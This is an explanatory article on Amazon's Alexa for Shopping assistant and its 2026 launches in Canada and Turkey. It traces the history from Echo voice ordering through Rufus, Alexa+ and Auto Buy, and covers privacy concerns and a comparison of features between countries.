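# Amazon's Alexa for Shopping in Canada and Turkey

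## Amazon's shopping assistants before May 2026

On 12 November 2026, Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping, the AI assistant for its online store, in Canada. *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported that it would reach all customers there over the following week. The same day, Amazon announced a beta in Turkey, which customers can use while the company continues to test and extend it. The assistant is called "Alexa ile Alışveriş" in Turkish, and shoppers reach it through the mobile app and amazon.com.tr (Karahan, 2026, *Amazon, alışveriş asistanını Türkiye'de kullanıma sundu*).

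By May 2026, Amazon had spent twelve years trying to get people to shop by speaking or writing to a machine in ordinary language. The early attempts went badly, and the later ones depended on software that did not exist when those attempts began.

### Searching and asking

Shoppers usually find products in an online store through the search bar. When a shopper types "grain free dog food", the search software finds listings that contain those words or closely related ones, and ranks them by factors such as past sales and, often, advertising. The shopper still has to open the listings, check the ingredients and read the reviews.

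Developers train a large language model on large amounts of text so that it can answer questions and write in ordinary language. A shopper can ask it what to feed a ten-year-old Labrador with a sensitive stomach, even if the right listing uses almost none of those words, and can then ask a follow-up without starting over. The model alone is of limited use in a shop because its training text stops at some date and does not include today's price or the number of bags in stock. The store's software therefore fetches listings, reviews and web pages relevant to the question and passes them to the model, which writes its answer from that material. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

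According to Amazon, Rufus, the shopping chatbot it introduced in 2024, used a router to pick a model for each question, choosing among Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model built on the store's data. For questions about products and trends, Rufus also drew on publications such as *The New York Times* and *Good Housekeeping*.

A generated answer can state something that no listing contains, whereas keyword search returns only real listings, even if it orders them badly. Even a faithful answer depends on the quality of its source text. When Amazon announced Rufus, it said that answers about a particular product would draw on the listing, customer reviews, and the questions and answers that customers post. Sellers write the listings, and Amazon already offered them generative AI to help, so a model may be summarizing sales copy that another model wrote.

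### Answering, filling the cart, placing the order

Companies use the words "assistant" and "agent" loosely, so a more useful way to sort these products is by what the software is allowed to do before the shopper has to step in. Buying a bag of dog food shows the differences.

At the lowest level, the software only answers questions. For example, a shopper asks which food suits an old dog, reads the explanation, then chooses a bag and pays for it. Amazon's AI Shopping Guides, released in the United States in October 2024, worked at this level (Amazon, 2024). They listed the features to consider for more than 100 types of product, including dog food, next to items for sale. At this level, bad advice can lead to a bad purchase only if the shopper acts on it.

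Rufus can also fill a shopper's cart. In late 2025, one of Amazon's sample requests for it was "Restock my pet supplies." Rufus looks through the shopper's past activity, finds the usual food and adds it to the cart. The shopper reviews the cart before checking out and can catch mistakes, such as the puppy version or the wrong size.

At the highest level, the software places the order. Auto Buy, a Rufus feature for members of Prime, Amazon's paid membership, let the shopper set a price at which to buy the same bag of dog food, say $40. The software checked the price frequently, ordered with the shopper's default payment method and address once the price fell that low, and sent a notice afterwards. The shopper had 24 hours to cancel for free. A request stayed active for up to six months, so the order might arrive long after the shopper had last thought about it, or after the dog's diet had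 changed.

Software that only answers questions is an assistant in the plain sense, while a shopping agent also carries out parts of the purchase, such as filling a cart or placing an order. Amazon still calls its products assistants when they do all of these things, so the name doesn't reliably indicate what a given version is allowed to do.

### Voice shopping on the Echo

Amazon's first attempt at a shopping assistant came in 2014, a decade before Rufus, when it began selling the Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa built in. Owners could order products through Alexa from the start, but few seem to have wanted to.

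The best-known figures on Alexa voice shopping come from an August 2018 report in *The Information*, which relied on two people briefed on Amazon's internal numbers. According to Retail Dive's summary, about 2% of Alexa device owners had bought anything by voice that year, and about 90% of those buyers had not done so again. A much larger share, 20%, had used Alexa for shopping information, with questions like "Where is my stuff?"

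Amazon rejected the figures and said that millions of customers shopped with Alexa, but it gave Quartz no figures of its own for *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018). That December, the company announced that voice orders over the holiday season had tripled from the year before (Reisinger, 2018, *Amazon Says Alexa Voice Shopping Tripled During 2018 Holiday Season*). Orders could have tripled from a very small number, and "millions of customers" could still be a low share of 50 million devices. Surveys from the period gave different results. Retail Dive cited one in which 16% of smart-speaker owners said they bought something by voice every month, along with a consultancy's forecast that voice shopping would grow from $2 billion to $40 billion by 2022.

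Later reporting supports the sceptics. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained internal documents showing that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, though that total also includes Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells. According to Thurrott's *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business*, Amazon had planned to sell the hardware at thin margins and earn the money back on later spending, but hardly anyone used an Echo to buy things. A former senior employee told the *Journal* about a worry that Amazon had hired 10,000 people and built "a smart timer". In September 2025, Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* still described timers and weather checks as Alexa's main uses.

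### Rufus, 2024

Rufus, by contrast, worked on a screen inside Amazon's store, where shoppers could see the products and read the answers at their own pace. Amazon released it in February 2024 as a beta for a small group of American customers in the mobile app. They could ask broad questions ("what to consider when buying headphones?"), compare types of product, or ask from a product's own page whether a jacket was machine washable. A chat box came up from the bottom of the screen, and customers could swipe it down to return to the ordinary search results. Amazon warned that the technology "won't always get it exactly right" and asked customers to rate the answers.

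By mid-July, all American shoppers had access to Rufus, which could by then also look up a customer's orders. iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Rufus AI Assistant Now Available to All U.S. Shoppers* (2024) gave "When are my dog treats arriving?" as a sample question. Rufus was still answering questions, but it answered this kind from the customer's account instead of the catalogue.

Amazon began offering the beta version of Rufus to selected Canadian customers on 29 October 2024, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon pilots 'Rufus' generative AI shopping assistant in Canada* (2024). The Canadian version did much the same as the first American one. Amazon presented it as a tool for researching, comparing and recommending products, and did not mention filling carts or placing orders. Amazon later extended it to all Canadian customers in the app and on desktop computers.

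### Alexa+ and Buy for Me, 2025

On 26 February 2025 Amazon presented Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant rebuilt on large language models. In *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*, Day and Gurman (2025) called it the biggest overhaul since the original. CXM.world's *Alexa+ boosts Amazon’s customer experience with all-new AI* (2025) reported that American customers would get a preview in March, free with Prime or for $19.99 a month without it. Prime started at about $15 a month, so hardly anyone had a reason to pay for Alexa+ separately.

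The hard part of building the new Alexa was getting it to take actions, such as dimming a lamp or ordering pet food, because a language model by itself only produces text. Amazon acknowledged that such models are good at conversation but have no built-in support for APIs, the interfaces programs use to give each other instructions. Its engineers therefore built a layer that connects the models to tens of thousands of services and devices. Alexa needs this layer to place orders, however well its models converse.

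In April 2025 Amazon began testing Buy for Me, a beta feature that let its agent complete purchases on other shops' websites for some American users of its shopping app. According to Amazon, when a shopper searches for a brand, a separate section below Amazon's own results shows products that Amazon does not sell. Tapping one marked "Buy for Me" opens a product page inside the Amazon app. If the shopper decides to buy, they confirm the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. The agent then goes to the brand's website and fills in the checkout using the customer's encrypted name, address and payment details.

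The shopper approves each purchase just before it happens, which gives them much more control than Auto Buy does. The brand's shop sends the confirmation and handles delivery, returns and customer service, so a shopper who bought through Amazon's app without visiting the brand's website still has to take any complaint to the brand. Amazon said it could not see a customer's other orders with the brand, and brands could choose whether to take part. The range grew quickly, from 65,000 products at the launch to more than half a million in a later count by Amazon.

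### Rufus becomes an agent

In November 2025, just before the busiest week of the holiday season, Amazon announced an update to Rufus with 50 technical upgrades and new features, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Two of the changes turned the chatbot into an agent.

One was memory, which now let Rufus store facts about each customer, from their shopping and from what they had typed in earlier conversations, and use them in later answers. In Amazon's example, if a customer who had once mentioned a golden retriever that sheds asked about a robot vacuum cleaner, Rufus would mention how well it handles pet hair. Customers could ask what Rufus had stored about them and add to it or correct it. Amazon also planned to include their activity on Kindle, Prime Video and Audible.

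The other change was that Rufus could act on what it had stored. A customer could write "Reorder everything we used to make pumpkin pie last week", and Rufus would add the ingredients to the cart and suggest substitutes for anything unavailable. iPhone users could also photograph a handwritten shopping list to add its items to the cart. Rufus also gained price history, price alerts and Auto Buy, and it could show the Buy for Me button when a shopper searched for a brand that Amazon did not carry. Within two years of its launch, it had moved through all three levels, from answering to ordering. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* notes that Amazon still labelled it a beta.

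Alexa+ was gaining much the same abilities. Engadget's *Amazon is rolling out new shopping features for Alexa+* described an option to have Alexa+ order a product automatically once its price dropped to a level the user had set, and advised switching this off before going away. Amazon was also sending its own agent into other companies' stores, while Engadget noted that it was trying to stop other companies' agents, such as the one in Perplexity's Comet browser, from making purchases in its store.

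Amazon now had two assistants with overlapping functions, Rufus in its online store and Alexa+ on its speakers. In May 2026, it merged Rufus into Alexa+ under the name Alexa for Shopping.

### What Canadians and Turks already had

Canadians already had access to both predecessors of Alexa for Shopping, Rufus and Alexa+. Amazon brought Alexa+ to Canada in autumn 2025 as an "Early Access" programme for English speakers, and the service was free during this phase. People could join by buying one of the new Echo devices or, if they already owned a suitable one, by signing up. Amazon planned to invite tens of thousands of Canadians a week. The shopping functions of Alexa+ included ordering. If a user said the paper towels were running low, for example, it would suggest the household's preferred brand and confirm the details before placing the order.

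Alexa+ opened to all Canadians on 11 June 2026, in English and French. Amazon set three terms of access:

| Customer | Price | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Prime member | No extra charge | Unlimited use on Alexa devices, Alexa.com and the Alexa app |
| Without Prime, paying | $27.99 a month plus tax | The same unlimited use |
| Without Prime, not paying | Free | Text chat on Alexa.com and in the app, with a cap on use |

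Amazon listed shopping in its store among the uses of the unlimited version. It described the free chat as a way to get quick answers, plan and do research, which sounds like little more than the answering level. iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* advised readers to get Prime instead of the standalone subscription because Prime adds free shipping. The site earns a commission on Amazon links, but the reasoning holds for anyone who orders regularly.

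Turkey had much less. The speaker maker Sonos, whose products can run Alexa, lists Turkey among the countries that get only an "international version" with fewer features and languages, and it does not list Turkish among Alexa's languages. The list covers only Sonos speakers, but it would very likely include Turkish if Alexa spoke it. Engadget's *Amazon’s AI-powered shopping assistant Rufus launches in Europe today* named Germany, France, Italy and Spain as the countries that followed Britain in 2024, and there is no sign of a Turkish launch in Rufus's remaining year and a half. Echo owners in Turkey could use a reduced Alexa in English or another supported language. The November 2026 beta was probably the first chance for most of Amazon's Turkish customers to ask the store a question in Turkish and get an answer.

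## The United States version, May to November 2026

On 13 May 2026, Amazon replaced the Rufus icon in its American store with a cursive "A" and began opening Alexa for Shopping to all customers in the country, which it expected to take about a week. Shoppers had to sign in to an account but did not need a Prime membership, an Echo device or the Alexa app. Digital Commerce 360 contrasted this with the monthly fee that people without Prime initially had to pay for Alexa+. The free assistant does less than Alexa+, and sends customers who want to set a timer or control their lights to the Alexa app or Alexa.com.

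Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president of conversational shopping, said in GeekWire's *Amazon unifies Alexa and Rufus as AI rivals move into online shopping* that the company merged the two assistants because they shared no memory, so customers who started a shopping "mission" in one had to start again in the other. Amazon kept much of Rufus. MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* reported that Rufus technology still ran parts of the service, and Amazon's guide to its functions now dates the assistant's launch to February 2024, the month Rufus first appeared.

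The larger changes were to the search bar, which could now answer questions, and the assistant's memory, which now covered both the store and the speakers. Amazon also put its whole store on the Echo Show, its smart speaker with a screen, starting with Alexa+ customers who owned the latest Echo Show 15 or 21.

### A question in the search bar

According to Amazon, Doug Herrington, the head of its stores business, explained the change by comparing the website to the old Sears catalogue. A printed book can present 20,000 items but not 200,000, and Herrington thought the website was reaching a limit of its own. Rufus was one attempt to address this, but shoppers had to tap its icon to use it. *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the new AI answers would appear by default for relevant queries, so they would also reach shoppers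 who weren't looking for a chatbot.

In one of Amazon's launch examples, the owner of a broken dishwasher types into the app's search bar that it is flashing an E07 error code. A keyword search would probably return spare parts, whereas this software first has to recognize the sentence as a request for help. Amazon says it can also recognize general questions ("How to plan a unicorn-themed birthday party"), comparisons between named products, and questions about the customer's own orders.

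To answer, the assistant then needs to know who made the dishwasher, because error codes differ between manufacturers. The owner has not said, but the system stored the make when they earlier asked Alexa+ on an Echo Show about detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher. The assistant can therefore look up the code in its product data or on the web and reply that it signals a drying problem, with some things to try before calling a technician. In Amazon's account, a reset fixes the machine without any purchase.

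The owner could continue in the same conversation. If they asked when they last bought pods, the assistant would check their past orders. If they asked for their usual pods, it would add them to the cart, and the owner would complete the checkout.

If the pods had been for a parent's kitchen, the assistant would have explained the wrong machine's code just as fluently, and the owner might not have noticed which make it had assumed. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* includes much the same warning about mistakes as Rufus did, and the same request for ratings, which help later versions more than the current user.

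Amazon has disclosed little about the models that do this work. In 2025 it named the models behind Rufus and said that Buy for Me also used Nova and Claude, which it ran through Bedrock, its service for renting models to developers. The launch post of May 2026 names no models. A similar mix is a fair guess, since Rufus technology still runs parts of the assistant, but Amazon could have replaced any of those models since 2025.

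Amazon has also not explained how the software distinguishes a question from a product search, or disclosed how often the assistant gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action. The company must have some idea of the error rate, since people review a very small sample of Alexa interactions and may judge whether a response was accurate and appropriate, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

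### Comparing products and reading up

Several of the functions only give advice. In the search results, a shopper can select a few products and have the assistant compare their features, prices and reviews side by side. On a product's page, a "Compare with Similar" button produces the same kind of comparison, but the software chooses the other products. Unlike shoppers who pick the products themselves, those who use the button do not know even roughly what was left out. Some caution is sensible because the assistant's recommendations can include sponsored products (Volvoikar, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop*).

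AI overviews appear without the customer asking for them. In the app, a short summary of a type of product, with advice on what to look for, appears above the search results, and product pages have their own summaries. In May, Amazon said that millions of customers already had the overviews and that it was extending them to everyone in the United States. Amazon still described the expansion as under way in its guide, updated on 29 October, so it is unclear whether everyone has them yet. Some product pages also have an explanation headed "Why you might like this", based on the customer's shopping preferences.

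For a large or unfamiliar purchase, the assistant can write a shopping guide. The AI Shopping Guides of 2024 covered a fixed set of product types, but customers can now request a guide by asking, for example, what they need for a home photography studio or what to consider when buying a surfboard. The guide compares features, prices and reviews from Amazon and the wider web, according to what matters most to the customer. Someone who has never surfed may not know what matters most in a surfboard and will have to rely on the guide for that too.

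With all of these functions, the shopper still chooses the product, buys it, and is responsible for checking the advice. In practice, checking means opening the listing and reading some of the reviews that the software summarized.

### Filling the cart, and a ten-dollar sunscreen

Like Rufus before it, the assistant can add items to a cart from a loose description, such as "add my regular dog treats", but the shopper still checks the cart and pays.

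Scheduled Actions do the same kind of work later or repeatedly. The customer taps a plus sign beside the message box, or just asks, and describes a task, such as adding healthy children's snacks to the cart every month. An action can also only send a notice, for instance when a favourite author publishes a book. Volvoikar compared the feature with Subscribe & Save, Amazon's older programme for regular deliveries, which ships goods without asking each time. A scheduled cart adds a step, but Volvoikar thought it might suit people who have received subscription deliveries when they didn't need them.

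In Amazon's most detailed example, a customer asks the assistant to add a particular sunscreen to the cart if its price drops to $10 and they have not bought it in the last two months. The software has to extract the product, the price condition, the condition about past orders, and the action to take when both conditions hold.

Suppose the sunscreen normally costs $14 and the customer last bought it on 1 May. On 10 June the price falls to $9.50 for a weekend. This meets the price condition, but only 40 days have passed since the last purchase, so the assistant doesn't add the sunscreen to the cart. On 8 July, 68 days after the purchase, the price falls to $10. Both conditions are now met, and the assistant adds it. If the June sale had lasted into July, the assistant should have added the sunscreen at the start of July, when two months had passed.

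The second condition keeps the customer from buying a bottle of sunscreen at every sale. But it relies on Amazon's order history, which does not include a bottle bought at a chemist's. Amazon does not say whether a larger bottle of the same sunscreen would count as a purchase, or whether a recurring action would add a second bottle while the first was still in the cart.

Amazon says that a Scheduled Action will either notify the customer or add items to the cart. The shopper still has to check out, and putting an item in an Amazon cart does not reserve its price. Someone who chose the cart option and doesn't look at it for a week may find that the sunscreen now costs $14.

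Two other functions also respond to a price, and they are easy to confuse with this one:

| What the customer sets up | What happens when the sunscreen reaches $10 | What the customer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Price alert | The assistant sends a notice | Decides whether to buy, then orders |
| Scheduled Action | The assistant adds it to the cart, if the other condition also holds | Reviews the cart and checks out |
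| Auto Buy | The assistant orders it and charges the default payment method | Nothing, unless they want to cancel within 24 hours |

### Placing orders

A customer can set a price alert as an amount or as a percentage off, and the assistant can show up to a year of past prices to help them choose a target. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* reported that Rufus checked prices every 30 minutes. If that interval still applies, the software could miss a price cut that lasts less than half an hour. Customers may also read even a prompt alert after the sale has ended, which is the main argument for Auto Buy.

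Auto Buy has more restrictions than Amazon's launch post mentions. Volvoikar noted that it still required Prime and worked only for products that Amazon ships from its own warehouses. *Amazon* (Cobalt_Blue_FF, 2026), a January post on the bargain-hunting forum Slickdeals, listed further rules from the Rufus period. A customer could have up to 200 active requests, but only one per product, each for a single unit, and coupons did not apply.

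Under the coupon rule, an Auto Buy request set at $10 would presumably not go through for a $12 sunscreen with a $3 coupon, even though a shopper would pay $9 at checkout. One reader of the forum post concluded that the feature was not much help in getting the best price. A forum post is weak evidence for these rules, and they may have changed since, but it still makes sense to check for coupons when setting a target price.

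Customers can also order by voice. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists commands such as "Buy [item] now" and "Check out my cart". Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?* explains that these orders use the account's default address and payment method. Voice purchasing is on by default. Customers can switch it off or require a spoken confirmation code, though others in the household may overhear the code.

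Alexa for Shopping also shows products from other shops, under the name Shop Direct. Customers can follow a link to buy from the shop itself or, for some products, press the Buy for Me button. In 2025 customers had to confirm each Buy for Me order, and neither the launch post nor the October guide mentions a change to that step.

Confirming the order does not protect the shopper from an out-of-date listing. Modern Retail (2026) reported in January that a vinyl sticker sold by a merchant named Chua appeared in Amazon's app with a photograph of trousers, which she does not sell. She also received orders for products that were out of stock or that she no longer offered, and had to cancel several and refund the buyers. Amazon says it takes product details from merchants' sites and refreshes them regularly. Chua's case shows that this did not always work, but one case does not establish how common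 such errors were.

### What the Echo and the store share

Mehta told GeekWire that customers should not have to think about where they started a conversation with Amazon. Amazon therefore keeps one memory for its store, Echo devices, Alexa.com, the Alexa app, Fire tablets and Fire TV, and information passes through it in both directions.

In most of Amazon's examples, a customer tells an Echo something and the store uses it later. A parent decides with Alexa's help to make a volcano for a school science fair, and the next day asks the shopping app for supplies for the project they talked about. Someone asks their Echo to remember that a nephew turns five on 29 July, and two weeks before the birthday the app can suggest toys for that age that will arrive on time. In an example from a later post, a customer mentions to an Echo Show that their sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours,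 and the store can then suggest flour.

In the other direction, a customer who finds a laptop too expensive can set a price alert in the shopping app. When their Echo announces a few days later that the price has dropped, they can tell Alexa to buy it. Purchases, browsing and typed conversations in the store also influence Alexa's answers outside the store.

These examples differ in how the information was stored. The uncle or aunt asked Alexa to remember the birthday, while the dishwasher's owner only asked about detergent and the system saved the make of the dishwasher. People can fairly easily keep track of what they have asked a system to remember, but it is much harder to track everything it might have gathered from ordinary questions.

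The memory is tied to a profile, so on a phone it depends on who is signed in. On a shared speaker, Alexa can tell members of the household apart with voice ID, which stores a model of each person's voice. However, Amazon warns that anyone using the household's Alexa devices may be able to access notes that a person has asked Alexa+ to remember.

A customer who wants to see or change what Amazon has stored can do so in several ways:

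- They can ask the assistant "What do you know about me?" and correct the answer in conversation. This covers details such as family members, pets, interests and diet.
- The About You page shows the personal details that shape recommendations and lets the customer edit or remove them. In the app, it is under the Me tab, behind the customer's name.
- Review Alexa History, in the privacy settings of the Alexa app, on the Echo Show and on Amazon's website, holds the conversations themselves. The customer can read or play back requests, see Alexa's responses, and delete recordings, transcripts and typed messages.

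Customers can also have Amazon automatically delete their recordings, transcripts and typed requests after three or 18 months. They can stop it from saving voice recordings, but it still keeps transcripts and typed requests for 30 days after the last interaction in a conversation. When a customer speaks a request into the shopping app, Amazon automatically deletes the recording and keeps the transcript until the customer removes it.

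### The privacy objection

At the launch, Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* briefly raised the objection that the service relies heavily on Amazon keeping records of people's shopping and conversations across devices. Shops have always known what their customers bought, but Amazon can also draw on what customers said in their kitchens about a school project or a broken appliance to sell them things.

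The objection goes back to 2025, when Amazon withdrew a setting that had kept some Echo users' voice recordings out of its cloud. AIhub's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon* (2025) reported that about 0.03% of users had turned it on. The change therefore affected few people directly, but it left everyone to choose between privacy and voice ID, which Alexa cannot use for people who refuse to have their recordings saved.

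Many people may care about privacy even when few use a privacy setting. In a 2026 survey of 1,081 online shoppers by Digital Commerce 360 and Bizrate Insights, more than 46% said retailers were unclear about how they used personal data. The question was about retailers in general, not Amazon.

Amazon replies that customers can review and manage everything they say to Alexa. The controls are more extensive than many companies offer, and asking the assistant what it has stored is easier than searching through menus. But deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete what the system learned from it. According to Amazon's FAQs, the company may still keep information the customer provided, records of what Alexa did, and the products they searched for. If the dishwasher's owner deleted the whole conversation about detergent, Amazon might still have a record that they own a Bosch.

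They could then remove the detail from the About You page. Amazon says the page lets customers remove information they don't want it to use for personalization, which is a narrower promise than erasing that information. Amazon may also keep copies that it has separated from the customer's identity, and any systems it has already trained on the data. Deletion takes "some time", with no stated limit, and the data may keep affecting Alexa's answers in the meantime.

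Amazon's help page for Alexa for Shopping mentions no setting that lets customers use the shopping assistant without giving it what they say to their speakers. The page advises people who don't want Amazon to use certain information, such as sensitive personal data, not to share it with Alexa. That advice is honest, but hard to follow when an ordinary question about detergent can leave a lasting record. It also doesn't protect the other people in Amazon's examples, such as the five-year-old nephew, who did not decide to share his birthday.

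Price alerts and Auto Buy raise another worry, because they require customers to tell the seller what they are willing to pay. In TWiT's *How Amazon's Alexa Will Change How You Shop Amazon.com*, Mikah Sargent doubted that Amazon would always point out the best deal. If the company knew a customer's maximum, it might not mention a lower price. Several people on Slickdeals had the same suspicion about Auto Buy in January. None of them had evidence that Amazon does this, and Amazon would risk a lot of trust for a small gain on each sale. Still, customers have no way to find out what else Amazon does with their target price, though they can look up the price itself.

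### From account chores to text messages

Amazon kept adding to the assistant over the autumn. In September, it added a way for customers to check whether an email, call or text message claiming to be from Amazon really was. About 360,000 customers a year had been asking customer service that question. Amazon can answer it by checking its record of the messages it has sent, and it automatically receives a report of every message a customer submits.

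A broader update on 29 October let Alexa for Shopping carry out more than 100 everyday tasks in a customer's account. It can create shopping lists, add items to a baby registry, and skip a Subscribe & Save delivery or change how often one comes. Customers can also ask about a charge they don't recognize, a gift card balance, a late refund or the renewal date of an Audible subscription. Sood (2026) observed in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* that none of these tasks is complicated, but finding the right option in Amazon's app can be a hassle.

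Rufus could already help with returns, cancellations and billing questions in 2025. The new version mainly widened the range of tasks and let the assistant do things it might previously only have explained. For these tasks, the shopper may only need to make the request. Amazon's examples show no separate confirmation before the assistant skips a delivery, so a customer whose request it misunderstood might not find out until supplies ran low.

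The same update added "Update Me When", which monitors Amazon and the wider web for news the customer has asked about, such as a new Kindle, a tour by a favourite musician or the next season of *Reacher*. It notifies the customer but does not make purchases.

On 6 November, Amazon began letting a small group of invited customers in the United States shop by text message. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026), customers accept Amazon's terms and link a phone number, and the assistant appears on their phone as a contact named "Alexa Shopping". Preferences and earlier conversations carry over from the app, the website and Alexa devices. Amazon planned to invite millions more people over the following weeks.

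Schock (2026), in *Amazon*, a report for the German site SmartHome Kompass, listed what the company said the text version could do. Customers can combine several errands in one message, such as dog food, a birthday present and kitchen roll. The assistant can also make a shopping list from a recipe or photograph, set price alerts and use Auto Buy. It places repeat orders only after the customer agrees. Schock relied on Amazon's announcement, noted that nobody had checked it independently, and advised users to set price limits and stored payment methods carefully. Scammers could now also imitate a text contact that takes orders, so the checking tool from September may help.

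With the announcement, Amazon said more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past twelve months. EconoTimes traced the figure to the company's results for the year to 30 September. The assistant was called Rufus for more than seven of those months, so the total is a poor measure of how many people the merger attracted. Amazon gave no separate figure for text messages.

While Amazon was giving its own agent more ways into the store, it was trying to keep other companies' agents out. KSEV Radio's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Amazon had recently blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, saying it appeared to enter the store without permission and save customers' login details. In March, Amazon also won a court order against Perplexity's Comet, but an appeals court overturned the ban in August, and the case continues.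 Amazon's security argument is reasonable, since letting another company's software hold a customer's password is risky. But if Amazon succeeds, people who don't want its agent to keep their history will have fewer alternatives.

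## The Canadian launch of 12 November 2026

Canada got Alexa for Shopping six months after the United States. Amazon announced the launch on Thursday 12 November and expected to reach every Canadian customer over the following week. The rollout would therefore finish around 19 November, the day Amazon Canada's Black Friday Week began.

In the shopping app, customers open the assistant by tapping an Alexa icon in the bottom navigation bar. Blake advised updating the app first. On a computer, the assistant is at the top of Amazon.ca, and customers can also type a question into the search bar. *Amazon launches AI shopping assistant in Canada* (Toneguzzi, 2026) also lists Echo Show devices, though it is unclear how many owners could use the assistant on them on the first day. Blake wrote that they "are getting" the full store on their screens but named no models. In the United States, Amazon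 had started with only two models and promised to add others soon.

The assistant is free to anyone signed in to an Amazon account and doesn't require a Prime membership, an Echo device or the Alexa app. These terms match the American ones and are simpler than those Amazon set for Alexa+ in Canada in June. When Canadians ask for something other than shopping, such as music, the assistant refers them to the Alexa app or Alexa.com, where the Alexa+ terms apply and people without Prime have to pay for unlimited use.

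### The Canadian and American versions compared

The most detailed list of the Canadian version's functions comes from an email that Amazon sent to iPhone in Canada on launch day. Blake published the list, and the table compares it with the American version at that date. "Not mentioned" means that the list leaves the function out, though Amazon may still offer it.

| Function | United States | Canada at launch |
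|---|---|---|
| Questions in the search bar, AI overviews | Yes | Present |
| Memory shared with Echo devices | Yes | Present |
| Shopping guides written on request | Yes | Present |
| Product comparisons | Yes | Present |
| Filling the cart, including from past orders | Yes | Present |
| Price history of up to 365 days | Yes | Present |
| Package tracking and order status | Yes | Present |
| Amazon's whole store on the Echo Show | On some models at first | Announced, models not named |
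| Price alerts | Yes | Promised |
| Scheduled Actions | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Auto Buy | Yes, with Prime | Not mentioned |
| Shop Direct and Buy for Me | Yes | Not mentioned |
| The wider set of account tasks added in October | Yes | Not mentioned |
| "Update Me When" | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Orders by text message | By invitation | Not mentioned |

The Canadian launch included nearly all the functions that help a customer decide what to buy. Most of the functions that may not be available in Canada either keep working after the conversation ends or extend to other companies' shops.

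Amazon promised price alerts in the "coming weeks and months", so they might not arrive before Black Friday, 15 days after the launch. Without them, a Canadian waiting for a television's price to drop could look up its past prices but might have to keep checking the current one. Blake noted that Canadians typically use outside services such as CamelCamelCamel to track prices.

The delay also makes it unlikely that Auto Buy, which charges the customer's card when a product reaches a target price, was available. Price alerts and Auto Buy both need software that tracks a product's price and compares it with the customer's target, and Rufus gained both functions in the same update in the United States.

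The descriptions of the two launches are also weak evidence that Auto Buy and Buy for Me are unavailable in Canada. In May, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reproduced Amazon's list of what the American assistant could help with, which included finding and comparing products, reordering essentials, managing a cart, buying at a target price and shopping from other online stores. Toneguzzi's summary of the Canadian version gives much the same list in much the same order, without the last two. Amazon may have cut them because Canadians could not use them, but a journalist may also have shortened the list.

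The account tasks are harder to judge. Sood described October's additions as open to all American customers, in the app and on the desktop site. Canadians can ask about a package or an order's status, as Americans already could with Rufus in 2024. It is unclear from Amazon's list whether Canadians can also have the assistant skip a Subscribe & Save delivery or explain an unfamiliar charge. A customer could find out by asking it, preferably starting with a harmless question, such as the date of the next delivery.

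The list also does not settle whether the assistant works in French, the first language of about a fifth of Canadians. Amazon clearly has most of what it would need to support French. It has offered Alexa+ in Canada in both English and French since June, and *Amazon a lancé Alexa pour vos Achats en France* (Boero, 2026) describes a version of the shopping assistant that opened to Amazon.fr customers the day after the Canadian launch. Amazon seems unlikely to withhold French from Canadian customers for long, but the launch in France does not show that the assistant worked in French on Amazon.ca in November.

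### Whether it can place an order

Amazon Canada's announcement is titled "Meet Alexa for Shopping, your personalized agentic AI assistant on Amazon". "Agentic" can mean anything from filling a cart to making purchases without being asked, and the coverage is no more precise. MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026) said the assistant could help fill a cart and "buy essential products", which sounds like placing an order.

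In its list, under cart building and reorders, Amazon says the assistant can find products among a customer's earlier purchases and add them to the cart, or start a new cart from a loosely worded request. A "reorder" here seems to only fill the cart, leaving the customer to check out. MobileSyrup may well be loosely describing the same feature.

On this evidence, the Canadian version is a shopping agent of the middle kind, which prepares a purchase and leaves the payment to the shopper. Loupia (2026) reported in *Après avoir bloqué l'IA de Meta, Amazon propose de faire ses achats* that the American version could by then also place orders, most recently by text message.

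Canadians can still have Amazon's software place an order by using Alexa+, which has offered this in Canada since its early-access phase and confirms the details with the customer first. A customer who asked the shopping app for their usual paper towels would have to check out themselves, but could ask an Echo for the same paper towels and have Alexa+ order them.

The Echo Show might close this gap. In the American version, a customer can ask Alexa to add their usual flour to an upcoming delivery, or to buy an item automatically when it reaches a target price (Auto Buy). Amazon has not said whether the store on Canadian screens offers either feature. Auto Buy seems unlikely to reach Canadian kitchen screens before it reaches the Canadian app.

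### Google's checkout in Canada

Google began rolling out an AI shopping feature in Canada on 4 November, eight days before Amazon's launch. The feature, which Google calls direct checkout, works in its Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) named the first stores as Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and some merchants that use Shopify.

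Suppose someone in Quebec City asks Gemini for a warm coat and likes one from Simons. They can buy it without opening the Simons website. Google Pay supplies the card and delivery address saved in their Google Wallet, and Google's software places the order with their permission. Simons remains the seller of record, so the customer would take a complaint to Simons.

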